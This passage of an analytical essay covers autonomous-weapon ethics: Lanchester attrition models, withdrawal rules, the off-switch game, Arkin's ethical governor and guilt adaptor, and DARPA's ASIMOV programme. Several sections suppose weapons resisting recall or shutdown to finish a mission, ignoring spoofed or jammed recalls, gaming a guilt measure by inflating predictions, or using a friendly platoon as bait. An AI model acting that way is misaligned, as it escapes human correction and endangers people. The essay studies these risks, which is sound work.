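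### Lanchester's square law

Matei supports his prediction with the work of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who modelled battles mathematically around the time of the First World War. In Lanchester's model of aimed fire, R red units fight G green ones, and

R′ = −gG and G′ = −rR

Here R′ and G′ are the rates at which the two numbers change, r is how many green units one red unit destroys in an hour, and g is how many red units one green unit destroys. The quantities rR² and gG² fall at the same rate, 2rgRG, so their difference stays constant throughout the battle. MacKay, in *Lanchester combat models*, calls rR² and gG² the two sides' fighting strengths. A force's strength is proportional to the quality of its units and to the square of their number, which gives the square law its name.

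If 100 red machines fight 80 green ones of equal quality to the finish, r and g cancel out. The difference is 100² − 80² = 3,600, so when green reaches zero, red still has √3,600 = 60 machines, having lost 40 to destroy 80. If both sides start with 100, the difference is zero and neither has any survivors. Strictly, both numbers only approach zero in the equations, but real forces consist of whole machines.

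The model contradicts Matei's law as he states it. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) derives a survivor formula that depends on g and r only through their ratio, so doubling both still leaves 60 machines. Matched forces wipe each other out however badly they shoot, and greater accuracy only makes it happen sooner. Under the solution for matched forces in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), two equal sides halve about every seven hours if each unit destroys 0.1 enemy units an hour, and about every three and a half hours if each destroys 0.2.

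Speed does matter if somebody might stop the battle, so part of Matei's argument holds. Suppose commanders need an hour to see how a fight is going and order a retreat. If each machine destroys 0.1 enemy machines an hour, two matched forces each lose about 10 per cent of their machines in that time. If each destroys one an hour, both forces lose about 63 per cent. Greater precision on both sides thus raises the losses that occur before people can intervene.

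Each side also has a reason to keep improving its machines. If the 80 green machines were twice as accurate as the 100 red ones, they would win with 37 left, so an army that holds back while its enemy improves may lose a battle it would have won. The force ratio is also a less reliable guide than Matei suggests when he writes that it alone could predict most automatic wars. MacKay notes that the model assumes everyone is fighting all the time. If red's 100 arrived as two separate groups of 50, green's 80 could defeat them one after the other, even without better accuracy, and would again have 37 left.

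The equations don't explain why anyone would fight to the finish. Matei adds that assumption when he imagines machines that pursue their goal at all costs. The outcome also matters more when people are nearby. Two uncrewed forces that destroy each other in an empty desert waste a great deal of money, but the same battle in a city or among soldiers also kills people.

### A withdrawal rule in place of fear

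Designers can make a force stop fighting without making it afraid. *Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (Hankin, 2024) studies a version of the Lanchester model in which two fleets of battleships try to sink each other, and a fleet that falls two or three ships behind surrenders at once. An army could use a similar rule to make its machines withdraw.

Suppose that in the earlier battle between 100 red machines and 80 green ones, green withdraws once it has lost a quarter of its force. When green is down to 60, red has √(3,600 + 3,600), or about 85. If green gets away safely, the two sides have lost about 35 machines between them, compared with 120 in a fight to the finish. Even if red is entirely fearless, green's withdrawal saves about 25 of red's machines and 60 of its own. Two matched forces of 100 that both stopped at 75 would lose 50 machines instead of 200.

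Such a rule guards against mutual destruction, as Matei wants fear to do, and it is easier to control. A commander can check the number and change it before a mission, or turn the rule off for a rearguard that must hold a bridge while others escape. Matei also writes that machine learning could identify the best moment to withdraw, which is hard to reconcile with his description of machines that never withdraw.

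The withdrawal rule also has weaknesses. An enemy who learns the threshold can aim to inflict just enough losses to make the force leave. Bad luck may put a small force two machines behind and make it withdraw from a battle it would have won, and retreating machines may be easy targets. A general aversion to being destroyed might cover dangers that no rule mentions, such as an unfamiliar weapon or a trap, and this is the best argument for something closer to fear. But such an aversion would protect the machine even when its survival is useful to no one. Neither fear nor a withdrawal rule would make the machine spare an operator who stood in the way of its mission.

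### Whether a machine that needs no defence may kill

A soldier who kills can often say that he would have died otherwise, but this defence does not apply to Arkin's robot. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that the qualities the robot's supporters praise are reasons not to make it lethal. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that robots will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and take risks that nobody could demand of a person. If so, they should be able to put an enemy out of action without trying to kill him.

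Wood's legal argument rests on necessity. International law prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". An army defeats another by causing casualties, and a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, whether dead or wounded. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, stated that disabling men is enough. Wood therefore wants robots to aim at the limbs or lower torso, or to capture people where possible, and to ask a human before using force they expect to be lethal. He also cites the engineer John Canning's "dream machine", which would disarm a soldier by taking his rifle and sawing it in half.

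The argument is weakest when someone else is in danger. If a gunman is firing at an infantry platoon, a robot may have to stop him immediately, but a man shot in the leg can keep firing. The platoon's safety can justify killing him even if the robot's safety counts for nothing. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, holds that states owe the citizens who fight for them every advantage at the least possible risk. A robot that could only wound might fail that duty. Many drones now in use carry explosives, which can't be aimed at a limb, and these drones have no way to take prisoners.

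Wood concedes that necessity would not rule out lethal machines if they fought better. But he argues that states must first show that they do, because states have a legal duty to review new weapons. States must also show that the machine, rather than a person, has to make the decision to kill. For cases where there is no time to ask an operator, he suggests only that operators could give a machine blanket permission in advance to use whatever force it finds appropriate, but this would allow most of what he set out to exclude.

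His argument is strongest for something like a robot guarding an ammunition store at night, with no people nearby. An intruder with a rifle threatens only equipment, and the robot can block his way, call for help or risk a closer look. Giving this robot Matei's fear would make it more dangerous, because the fear would raise L and give the robot a motive to shoot early. That motive wouldn't give the robot a soldier's right to defend his life unless the robot had moral status.

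### Survival as a means to the mission

Leaving out a survival motive doesn't guarantee the indifference that Arkin wants. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, a weapon that can plan ahead may protect itself to finish its task. Suppose the drone on the road earns 10 points for each truck it stops and loses none for being destroyed. If it expects to stop four more trucks before dark, being destroyed now would mean missing out on 40 points. So when it meets a man who may be an attacker, L is 40, and the drone shoots if p is above 71 per cent. A drone that always destroys itself in its single attack has no later targets to survive for, but it still has a reason to survive until it strikes. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tested language models for self-preservation and found that agents' compliance with an order to fetch treasure changed when the route crossed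 lethal poison.

A machine that protects itself for the sake of its mission may also resist recall, because coming home is safe but ends its chance of completing the mission. A machine that valued survival for its own sake might accept recall, but it would resist if its commander ordered it into a hopeless position or tried to scrap it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let people stop it. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow or stop it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

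Suppose a drone has found a column of trucks. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that they carry ammunition and a 40 per cent chance that they carry refugees. Attacking would be worth +10 to its commander in the first case and −20 in the second, so attacking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Abandoning the attack is worth 0. If the drone asks an operator who knows what is in the trucks, she will allow the attack if they carry ammunition and stop it if they carry refugees, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The drone does best by asking and leaving the off switch alone, because the operator's decision depends on what is in the trucks, which the drone has only estimated.

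The result depends on the drone's uncertainty. If it were sure that the attack was worth +10, asking a perfect operator would gain it nothing, and asking one who wrongly refused one attack in ten would reduce the average to 9. A weapon that treats its mission score as a complete and correct statement of what its commander wants has the same certainty, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped. The operator must also be reasonably reliable. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, asking is worth 6 − 14e, and once she is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time, the drone does better to give up the attack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

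### What jamming does to the off switch

Jamming cuts the drone off from the operator's information. With the link completely dead, the drone can no longer get the 6 points, and its best choice is to abandon the attack, which scores 0. But this depends on the numbers. In the table's second column, the chance of ammunition rises to 80 per cent. In the last row, an answer gets through one time in four and the drone treats silence as a refusal.

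| What the drone does | 60% chance of ammunition | 80% chance of ammunition |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks without asking | −2 | 4 |
| Abandons the attack | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, with a working link | 6 | 8 |
| Asks, with a badly jammed link | 1.5 | 2 |

In the first column, the drone should still ask its commander. In the second, jamming makes it attack when it would otherwise have asked, even though it will hit refugees one time in five. If the commander wants it to hold fire anyway, making it uncertain about his wishes won't be enough. He needs a hard constraint, such as the approval lock, and must accept that the drone then can't attack while jammed.

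False signals cause a similar problem. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision because she makes it for a reason. A shutdown caused by lightning carries no information about whether the action was good. If an enemy sends so many false recalls that the drone can't pick out the real ones, it has little reason to obey any of them. Authentication helps by letting the drone distinguish the commander's signals from false ones.

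Even with a secure link, the operator may not know everything the drone knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models cases where each side has private information. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the human knows which version of the operating system she runs. New code on the old system crashes the computer and loses the pair 5 points, while old code on the new system merely fails and loses them 1. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the pair average 1 point. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, they average 1.75. The human therefore does better when the assistant doesn't ask in cases where a mistake would do little harm.

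A drone that can see the trucks might likewise serve its commander better by sometimes acting without asking, provided its estimates are sound. Commanders may want it to ask anyway, because they can't be sure the estimates are sound. The model also assumes that asking has no drawbacks, whereas in combat it takes time. More communication never lowers the best score the two sides can reach together, but Garber and colleagues proved that adding a limited channel can make the machine defer less often. An army that restores a narrow link to a jammed drone therefore can't assume the drone will ask permission more often.

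## Law and guilt as limits on killing

Arkin's hopes for robots always rested on legal limits as well as on their willingness to be destroyed. In a three-year project for the US Army Research Office that began in 2006, his laboratory designed software to keep a weapon within the law of armed conflict. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) called this software an artificial "conscience". One part, the ethical governor, checks each attack before the robot fires. Another, the ethical adaptor, takes weapons away if an attack does more damage than the robot predicted.

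### Turning law into rules

Designers who want a weapon to respect the law can work from rules that are already written. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, lists two principles besides distinction (telling fighters from civilians) and proportionality (avoiding excessive harm): an attack must bring a military advantage, and it must not cause unnecessary suffering. Distinction also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. Commanders then add rules of engagement, orders about the use of force that military lawyers help to write. These orders can be stricter than the law but not looser.

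Arkin's project also included an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. Respondents were more willing to apply a standard to robots the more concrete it was, so they were most willing to apply the laws of war and least willing to apply "additional moral standards". About two-thirds wanted robots held to higher standards than soldiers. The sample was far from representative. The typical respondent was a well-educated Western man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots.

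### How the ethical governor decides

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The rest of the robot can propose any attack, but the command reaches the weapon only if the governor permits it. Unlike an approval lock, the governor doesn't need a person to respond, so it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio.

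Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how the governor evaluates each proposed attack. It takes in the proposal, the robot's sensor readings, mission data such as the boundaries of the permitted attack zones, and any outside intelligence. It turns these into simple statements, for example that the target is inside a permitted zone or close to a medical facility, and then runs four checks.

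1. Identification. The robot must be certain enough that the target is an enemy. If it isn't, it holds fire and can move to get a better look.
2. Prohibitions. These come from the law and the rules of engagement. If even one applies, the governor blocks the attack.
3. Obligations. At least one rule of engagement must positively require the attack. If none does, the robot holds fire, even though the attack would be lawful.
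4. Proportionality. The governor looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep civilian harm within the limit for that target.

Each rule has an on/off switch, a description that a person can read, and a logical condition that the software can test. The rule protecting cultural property, for instance, applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. If an enemy has surrendered or been wounded, the robot reclassifies him as a noncombatant and tells friendly forces to take him prisoner, whereas Ukraine's points tariff may reward a second strike on him.

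If the designers forget an obligation, the robot fails to attack a target it should have attacked, but if they forget a prohibition, it may attack something it should have spared, such as a school bus in a convoy. Under the law, a hospital can also lose its protection if the enemy fights from it. The prototype's simple conditions do not allow for this exception, and adding it would require the robot to recognise such misuse.

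A human can overrule the governor. Arkin (2010), in *What's Next Indeed! Embedded Ethics, Deception, Dignity, and Intimacy Perhaps?*, wrote the rule as

permission to fire = override XOR (no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies)

XOR means that exactly one side must be true, so an override reverses the governor's decision. The operator can use it to force a blocked attack or to stop an approved one. Taken literally, this is dangerous, because the governor keeps reassessing the scene. If an operator overrides an approved attack and the target then moves next to a hospital, the governor blocks the attack, and the override turns that block into permission to fire. Separate commands for "fire" and "stop" would avoid the problem.

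### The convoy and the funeral

Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy inside its attack zone. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The aircraft's control software proposes an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified in these tests. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and the rules of engagement require attacks on convoys, so the governor next assesses proportionality.

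The governor starts with the most effective weapon, in this case the bomb. The team had given it a 90 per cent chance of stopping a small convoy and the missile 20 per cent, both hypothetical figures. The governor tries one release position after another, discards any that breaks a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If even that causes too much damage for a target of this importance, it moves to the next weapon. In the convoy scenario it stays with the bomb, because it finds a release position that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die.

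A prohibition protects the hospital however important the convoy is, while the apartment building is safe only because the convoy isn't important enough to justify destroying it. The prototype ranked targets from 1 to 5 and allowed a high level of collateral damage for those ranked 5, so a commander who raised the convoy's rank could have removed the protection from the apartments but not from the hospital.

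Arkin and colleagues say the design follows the principle of double intention, from the philosopher Michael Walzer. The principle requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, as well as not intending them. The search does this only in part, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, without checking whether a smaller one would have spared the taxi. In the team's figures, a missile endangers civilians within 20 feet and a bomb within 2,000. One missile would probably have failed, but if each had an independent 20 per cent chance of stopping the convoy, four would have succeeded 59 per cent of the time. Whether the bomb's higher chance of success justifies the risk to the taxi is a moral question, but the search selects the bomb simply because it considers the bomb before the missiles.

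In another scenario, which the team based loosely on a real event, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral. They are inside the attack zone and the aircraft has identified them correctly, but the governor treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack. It also reports which rule blocked the attack, so that the planning software can look for a permitted alternative and the human commander knows why the aircraft didn't attack. The governor does the same when every weapon and position fails the proportionality check.

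All of this depends on target recognition, which is still an unsolved problem. Arkin and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at it eventually. A governor that receives the description "enemy convoy" for vehicles carrying refugees will apply its rules correctly to a false description. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

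### Law as a limit or as a price

Arkin made prohibitions absolute rather than adding a penalty to the robot's score, and invented figures for the convoy show why. Suppose stopping the convoy adds V points to the score, and each expected civilian death subtracts 100.

| Action | Chance of stopping the convoy | Expected civilian deaths | Score if V = 500 | Score if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
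| Bomb that damages the hospital | 90% | 3 | 150 | 600 |
| Bomb that spares the hospital | 60% | 1 | 200 | 500 |
| Missile | 20% | 0.1 | 90 | 190 |
| Hold fire | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If civilian deaths only subtract points from the robot's score, it spares the hospital when the convoy is worth 500 points and hits it when the convoy is worth 1,000. It switches when the convoy's value, V, reaches about 667. A commander who wanted the robot to try harder could raise V without thinking about the hospital.

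With a prohibition on damaging hospitals and a ceiling of one expected civilian death, the robot chooses the second bomb in both columns. Raising V can no longer make it attack the hospital. But with a ceiling, a tiny change in an estimate can force a different choice. If the estimate for the second bomb rose from 1 to 1.01 deaths, a difference no sensor could measure reliably, the robot would have to use the missile, and its chance of stopping the convoy would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

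Arkin's governor combines the two approaches. Its prohibitions are fixed, but its limit on collateral damage rises with the importance of the target, so mission value still affects what it permits. Commanders can therefore loosen the proportionality check, but they can't cancel a prohibition this way. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a later research project on how a robot should handle ethical frameworks that give different answers.

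The rising ceiling is also the hardest part to defend against critics such as the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who doubt that moral judgements can be turned into calculations at all. Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, but there is no common unit for a child's life and a destroyed bridge. Two careful commanders can disagree about the same strike. A table of importance and damage levels always gives an answer, but only because somebody chose the numbers, and Arkin's team described its own numbers as purely hypothetical.

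A defender can reply that armed forces already estimate collateral damage before planned strikes, and that a table written calmly in advance may be better than a judgement made under fire. That is a fair defence of setting an upper limit, but a weaker one of letting the table decide that a strike is justified, because a target's military value changes. The convoy may lose its value within hours if the bridge it was heading for falls. A commander who knows this will reconsider, but the robot will use the level it received before take-off unless someone updates it.

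### Guilt as a number

The governor can rely on bad estimates and approve an attack that goes wrong. Arkin and Patrick Ulam designed the adaptor for such cases and presented a prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). Guilt here is a stored number that changes what the robot does, and they don't claim that the robot feels anything. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin says he chose guilt because psychologists have found it can lead people to change their behaviour constructively. Guilt also concerns a particular act, while shame concerns the whole person.

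Before an attack, the governor estimates the civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. Afterwards, the robot makes a second estimate using its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. Guilt increases if, for any type of damage,

actual damage − expected damage > t

where t is the error that the designers are willing to tolerate. With t at zero, a single unexpected civilian casualty is enough. Criticism from a human operator can also add guilt.

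To decide how much, the team adapted a model by the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, who had studied when people feel guilty:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a(β − θ)

P is the probability that a person feels guilty, β is how strongly the situation provokes guilt, θ is the person's own threshold and a is a weight for the situation. If β equals θ, the chance is 50 per cent. The adaptor drops the probability and uses the right-hand side as an amount of guilt:

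G = a(β − θ)

To find β, the robot multiplies four measures of damage by their weights and adds the results, along with any operator criticism. The simulation used these weights:

- Friendly casualties have an infinite weight, so a single one brings guilt to its maximum.
- Each civilian casualty counts 1.
- Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed count 50 for each step by which the robot underestimated them.
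- Excess damage to civilian buildings counts 25 for each step.

The weight *a* falls as the mission becomes more important. It is 1 for a low-priority mission, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.5 for a high one. The team stressed that all these numbers were arbitrary placeholders.

The robot's guilt adds up over the mission and never falls. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, lowest for the most destructive weapons, and the robot can no longer use a class once its guilt passes that threshold. At maximum guilt, which was 100 in the simulation, the robot loses all its weapons but can still fly reconnaissance. The weapons stay off until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator explicitly accepts responsibility for switching them back on.

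### A simulated patrol

In the simulation, an uncrewed helicopter patrolled between two attack zones with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombed an enemy unit in the first zone, expecting no civilian casualties and no serious damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that two civilians had died, and the robot saw that it had badly damaged a building nearby. This was a medium-priority mission, so the guilt was

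0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The calculation uses no personal threshold and no operator criticism, which amounts to setting both at zero. It also leaves out friendly casualties. Zero casualties multiplied by an infinite weight is undefined, so a programmer has to handle that case separately.

At a guilt level of 57.75, the robot lost its bombs but kept its missiles. It used them on a target in the second zone and again caused more civilian casualties than it had predicted. Its guilt reached the maximum, and the adaptor disabled all its weapons.

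The result depends heavily on *a*. If the second attack had killed one civilian, this had been a one-step underestimate, and no building had suffered excess damage, the attack would have added *a* × 51.

| Mission priority | a | Guilt after the first attack | Guilt after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 128 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 96 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 64 |

The same deaths would disarm the robot completely on a low-priority mission but leave it with at least one weapon on the other two, provided the chain gun's threshold was above 96. If the bombs' threshold was 50, the robot on a high-priority mission would still have them after the first attack. The reason for taking the bombs away is that the robot's damage estimates are unreliable, and a high priority doesn't make them more reliable, though it can justify accepting more civilian harm.

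### What guilt cannot repair

The adaptor does nothing until somebody has died, which is the most obvious objection to it. Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot able to stop using its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one without such a mechanism. This is reasonable for a backup to the governor, but the adaptor does nothing for the people the first bomb kills, and it is useless in a drone that destroys itself on its first strike. Arkin's slides suggest a partial answer, which is to apply the restrictions that follow one drone's mistake to all similar machines.

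The adaptor also doesn't correct the cause of the mistake. The simulated helicopter switched to a smaller weapon, but its damage estimates were no better, and the second attack also hurt more civilians than estimated. The team's design includes a post-mission review that could add new prohibitions, but they hadn't built that part.

Another weakness is that the adaptor responds more to unexpected harm than to total harm. If the governor predicts twenty civilian deaths, approves the attack and twenty people die, the difference is zero, so the robot accumulates no guilt. A machine that learned to avoid guilt could do so by predicting more deaths. The governor limits this because it uses the same predictions to decide whether to allow an attack, so a robot that exaggerated them would lose permission to fire. The limit is weakest for the most important targets, where a high level of damage is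 permissible anyway.

The robot must also detect the harm it has done, but from the air its cameras may show a collapsed wall and not the family underneath. Arkin and colleagues' robot doesn't have to rely on its own cameras, since soldiers on the ground reported the two deaths in the simulation. But drones often strike far behind enemy lines, where no friendly soldiers can check. An enemy might also disarm the robot by faking damage reports or operator criticism.

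### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Neither the governor nor the adaptor provides a way to compare one weapon's behaviour with another's. In January 2024, DARPA started a programme to develop such a method. Its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), asked for measures of how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready a given weapon is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or write software for them.

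Contractors generate simulated combat scenes and make them progressively harder, for example by adding enemy deception, changing the rules of engagement or reducing communication bandwidth. They then examine what the weapon identified, how it interpreted its surroundings and how it decided whether to attack. They need access to these intermediate steps as well as the final decision, and that access is easier to get with a system of written rules like the governor than with a large trained network.

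DARPA also set targets for the benchmarks themselves. Coverage is the share of situations that a benchmark can assess accurately, and the target for the first phase was 80 per cent. Repeatability is the share of near-identical scenes that receive the same score, and the first target was 68 per cent. In the second phase, the target for both was 95 per cent. A benchmark that gave every weapon the same mark would be perfectly consistent, so DARPA's formal definition counts how often the benchmark returns the correct level, but somebody still has to decide what the correct level is.

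By December 2024, DARPA (2024) had awarded seven contracts, to companies including Lockheed Martin, RTX and Saab and to the University of New South Wales. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that the university works with Arizona State University. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

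Arkin is working on the problem with Lockheed Martin, and their paper reuses the scene of the convoy between the hospital, the apartments and the taxi. They propose a score made of a number and optional letters. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, a 1 means it meets the minimum legal standard as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that standard. An added A means the weapon actively tries to reduce civilian harm, as double intention requires, and a B means it takes account of honour. The team bases the score on the difficulty of the mission and the weapon's design, both of which they assess beforehand, and on the weapon's behaviour in many simulated variations of the scene.

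Such a score would be easy for a commander to read, but it could hide differences between missions. A weapon rated 1A in daylight over open country might deserve a 0 in a city at night, so the rating must come with a description of the missions it covers. DARPA also wants to judge a weapon's ethical reasoning separately from technical skills such as recognising objects. That helps engineers find the source of a failure, but a commander needs to know about both, because a weapon that reasons well can still kill civilians if it misidentifies its target.

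In January 2026, DARPA's *ASIMOV* page still described the programme's aims and gave no results. DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional. Counting from the contract announcement in December 2024, the second phase would finish around the end of 2026 if DARPA went ahead with it.

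## Attachment to comrades and civilians

Gordon Johnson thought it an advantage that a machine doesn't care when the soldier next to it has been shot. Many soldiers, though, have told researchers that they keep fighting because they care about the people beside them. This bond makes soldiers take risks for one another, but it also leads some to take revenge on civilians and hide each other's crimes. Designers who want a machine to look after its human teammates have to decide how much of the bond to copy.

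### What soldiers say keeps them going

During the Second World War, the US Army showed its conscripts a series of films called *Why We Fight*, about the principles at stake. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer surveyed combat infantrymen for *The American Soldier* (1949) and found little sign that these principles motivated them. He asked what most made them want to keep going and do as well as they could. The most common answer was getting the war over and going home, followed by the ties within their group. When he asked what supported them in combat, they mentioned prayer most often and loyalty to the other men second.

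In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, Shils and Janowitz (1948) used interviews with German prisoners to explain why many soldiers fought on after Germany had plainly lost. They attributed this mainly to the primary group, the men a soldier lived and fought with in his company. As long as this group met his physical needs and gave him affection and respect, he worried less about himself. Allegiance to Hitler played a secondary part.

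Soldiers' letters studied by the historian Stephen Fritz, and excerpted in Library of Social Science's *Great Authors on World War II* (2016), are harder to explain by old friendships alone. One soldier, Will Thomas, described his loneliness after losing his old comrades, then praised the attitude of the men around him. If old friendships had been all that held units together, such losses should have broken them. Fritz also describes how army leaders promoted the Nazi idea of a "national community" to create unity. Prisoners' statements and soldiers' letters are both biased, however. Prisoners had good reason to talk to their captors about comradeship rather than Nazism, and soldiers writing home had reason to sound brave.

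In *Why They Fight*, Wong, Kolditz and colleagues (2003) put Stouffer's question to both sides in the Iraq War. They interviewed more than 30 Iraqi prisoners, over a dozen reporters who had travelled with American units, and more than 40 American soldiers and marines, most of whom had just come from three weeks of fighting. The Americans most often said they fought for their buddies. Nearly all the Iraqis said they had fought because they feared punishment by the ruling Baath Party, and several had scars from earlier attempts to desert.

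Friendship made the American soldiers feel that they must not fail one another. It also let each soldier concentrate on his own job, because he trusted the others to protect him. One driver said he could see only the road ahead and relied on a friend to watch everywhere else.

The contrast with the Iraqis doesn't prove that friendship made the difference, because their units were also badly trained and at 40 per cent strength or less. One officer ordered to defend the edge of an oil field had no map, no plan and no contact with his headquarters. The prisoners were also speaking under guard, while the camp was releasing hundreds of men a day.

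### Liking one another or sharing a task

Civilian scholars Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin challenged Wong's conclusions in 2006. Palm Center's *Scholars Debate Combat Motivation Of U.S. Soldiers* (2006) summarises the exchange. The critics distinguished social cohesion (how much group members like one another) from task cohesion (how committed they are to a shared goal). They argued that earlier research linked performance to task cohesion but showed no reliable correlation with social cohesion, and that too much friendship can produce cliques. Wong replied that they had missed his point, because he had studied why soldiers carry on despite the danger rather than how well they fight.

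Both claims can be true, since a devoted crew may still shoot badly. But Wong's team went beyond explaining motivation and credited the US Army's superiority partly to the trust between its soldiers. They couldn't test that because they didn't interview less close-knit American units for comparison.

The critics' distinction has its own weakness. *The Misconceived Construct of Task Cohesion* argues that working well together on a task is a form of performance, and so can't also be a cause of it. If so, the correlation the critics relied on results partly from how task cohesion is defined. Each side also had a stake in the answer. At the time, the American military excluded openly gay people on the grounds that they would harm cohesion, and Belkin directed a research centre on the policy. Three of the four people who wrote *Why They Fight* were serving officers, and the Army was reorganising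 its units to keep soldiers together for longer.

### Devotion to a cause

Many of the American soldiers in Wong's study also said that they were fighting to free the Iraqis. They tended to give this reason for the later stage, after they had met cheering civilians, and to name their friends as the reason when describing the fighting itself. The sociologist Charles Moskos, who had interviewed soldiers in Vietnam, thought that friendship keeps a soldier fighting only if he believes, perhaps without realising it, that his society is worth defending.

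The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Ángel Gómez give the cause a larger role. They study "devoted actors", people who hold a sacred value, one they refuse to trade for money or comfort, and who also feel inseparable from a group, which the researchers call identity fusion. Gómez et al. (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, questioned 56 men who had fought Islamic State at the Iraqi village of Kudilah (19 Kurdish regional troops, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen). The researchers asked them to choose between their sacred values, such as an independent Kurdistan, and the groups they were fused with. Eighty-six per cent chose at least one value over a group, and 59 per cent chose one over their own family. In an online study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77 per cent chose their family.

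Fighters who put the value first also said they would make greater sacrifices. But the scale asked about sacrifices for that value, so this result partly repeats the choice they had just made. Their wounds are better evidence than the questionnaire, since just over half of the men had been hurt in battle, and the wounded expressed more willingness to sacrifice. Still, the direction of cause is unclear, because a wound may deepen a man's commitment as well as result from it.

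Researchers still disagree about whether loyalty to comrades or to a cause matters more to people who fight. Atran, Sheikh and Gómez (2014) proposed in *For Cause and Comrade* that people make the greatest sacrifices when committed to both. In *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model*, Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016) reported support for this from two studies, one of 260 Moroccans. Atran (2025) still holds this view in *What Sustains Wars*. Villegas (2026) argues instead in *Becoming, Not Joining* that belonging to a small, close group is the most durable motive, because ideology can't explain why frightened and exhausted people continue.

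### Revenge and silence

Soldiers can care deeply for their own group and very little for anyone outside it. Militaries deliberately encourage loyalty between members and discourage empathy towards the other side, according to *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* (2022). A close group can also turn against its own army. Wong and colleagues cite nearly 800 cases of "fragging" in Vietnam between 1969 and 1972, in which American soldiers attacked their superiors, often with fragmentation grenades. Devotion to a cause is no safer than loyalty to a group. People who call a value non-negotiable are more willing to endorse killing civilians to defend it, according to research reviewed in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (2021).

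Attachment to comrades can turn into a wish for revenge when one of them is lost. The army survey behind Arkin's case for robots linked the loss of a team member to ethical violations. Arkin also lists heavy friendly losses among the standard explanations of war crimes, and such losses preceded the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. In the same survey, more than a third of respondents would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.

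Attachment also discourages witnesses from coming forward. In the same survey, 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. If eight marines saw such a killing and each independently had a 40 per cent chance of reporting it, there would still be a 98 per cent chance that at least one did. A crime therefore usually stays hidden only if the witnesses keep silent together, which is more likely in a close group because its members share loyalties and have to go on living with one another.

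### What a machine would need from attachment

Friendship helps soldiers overcome fear for their own lives. A machine that places no value on its survival doesn't need friendship for this purpose, but one might if its designers have followed Matei's advice and made it afraid of destruction.

A robot's human teammates still need to trust it. It could watch the driver's flank as Taylor did without liking him, but the driver would have to know from experience that it was reliable. Moskos suspected that soldiers bond largely out of self-interest, because each man needs the others to protect him. If so, a dependable machine could do its share of the protecting without attachment.

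An autonomous weapon also needs a reason to help without being ordered to. A drone rewarded only for stopping trucks would fly past an infantry platoon under fire. It might even let the enemy find the platoon if that drew more trucks into range, which would be a mild case of mission individuation. Its designers could prevent this with a protective objective, such as keeping the platoon alive, and a constraint against using the platoon as bait.

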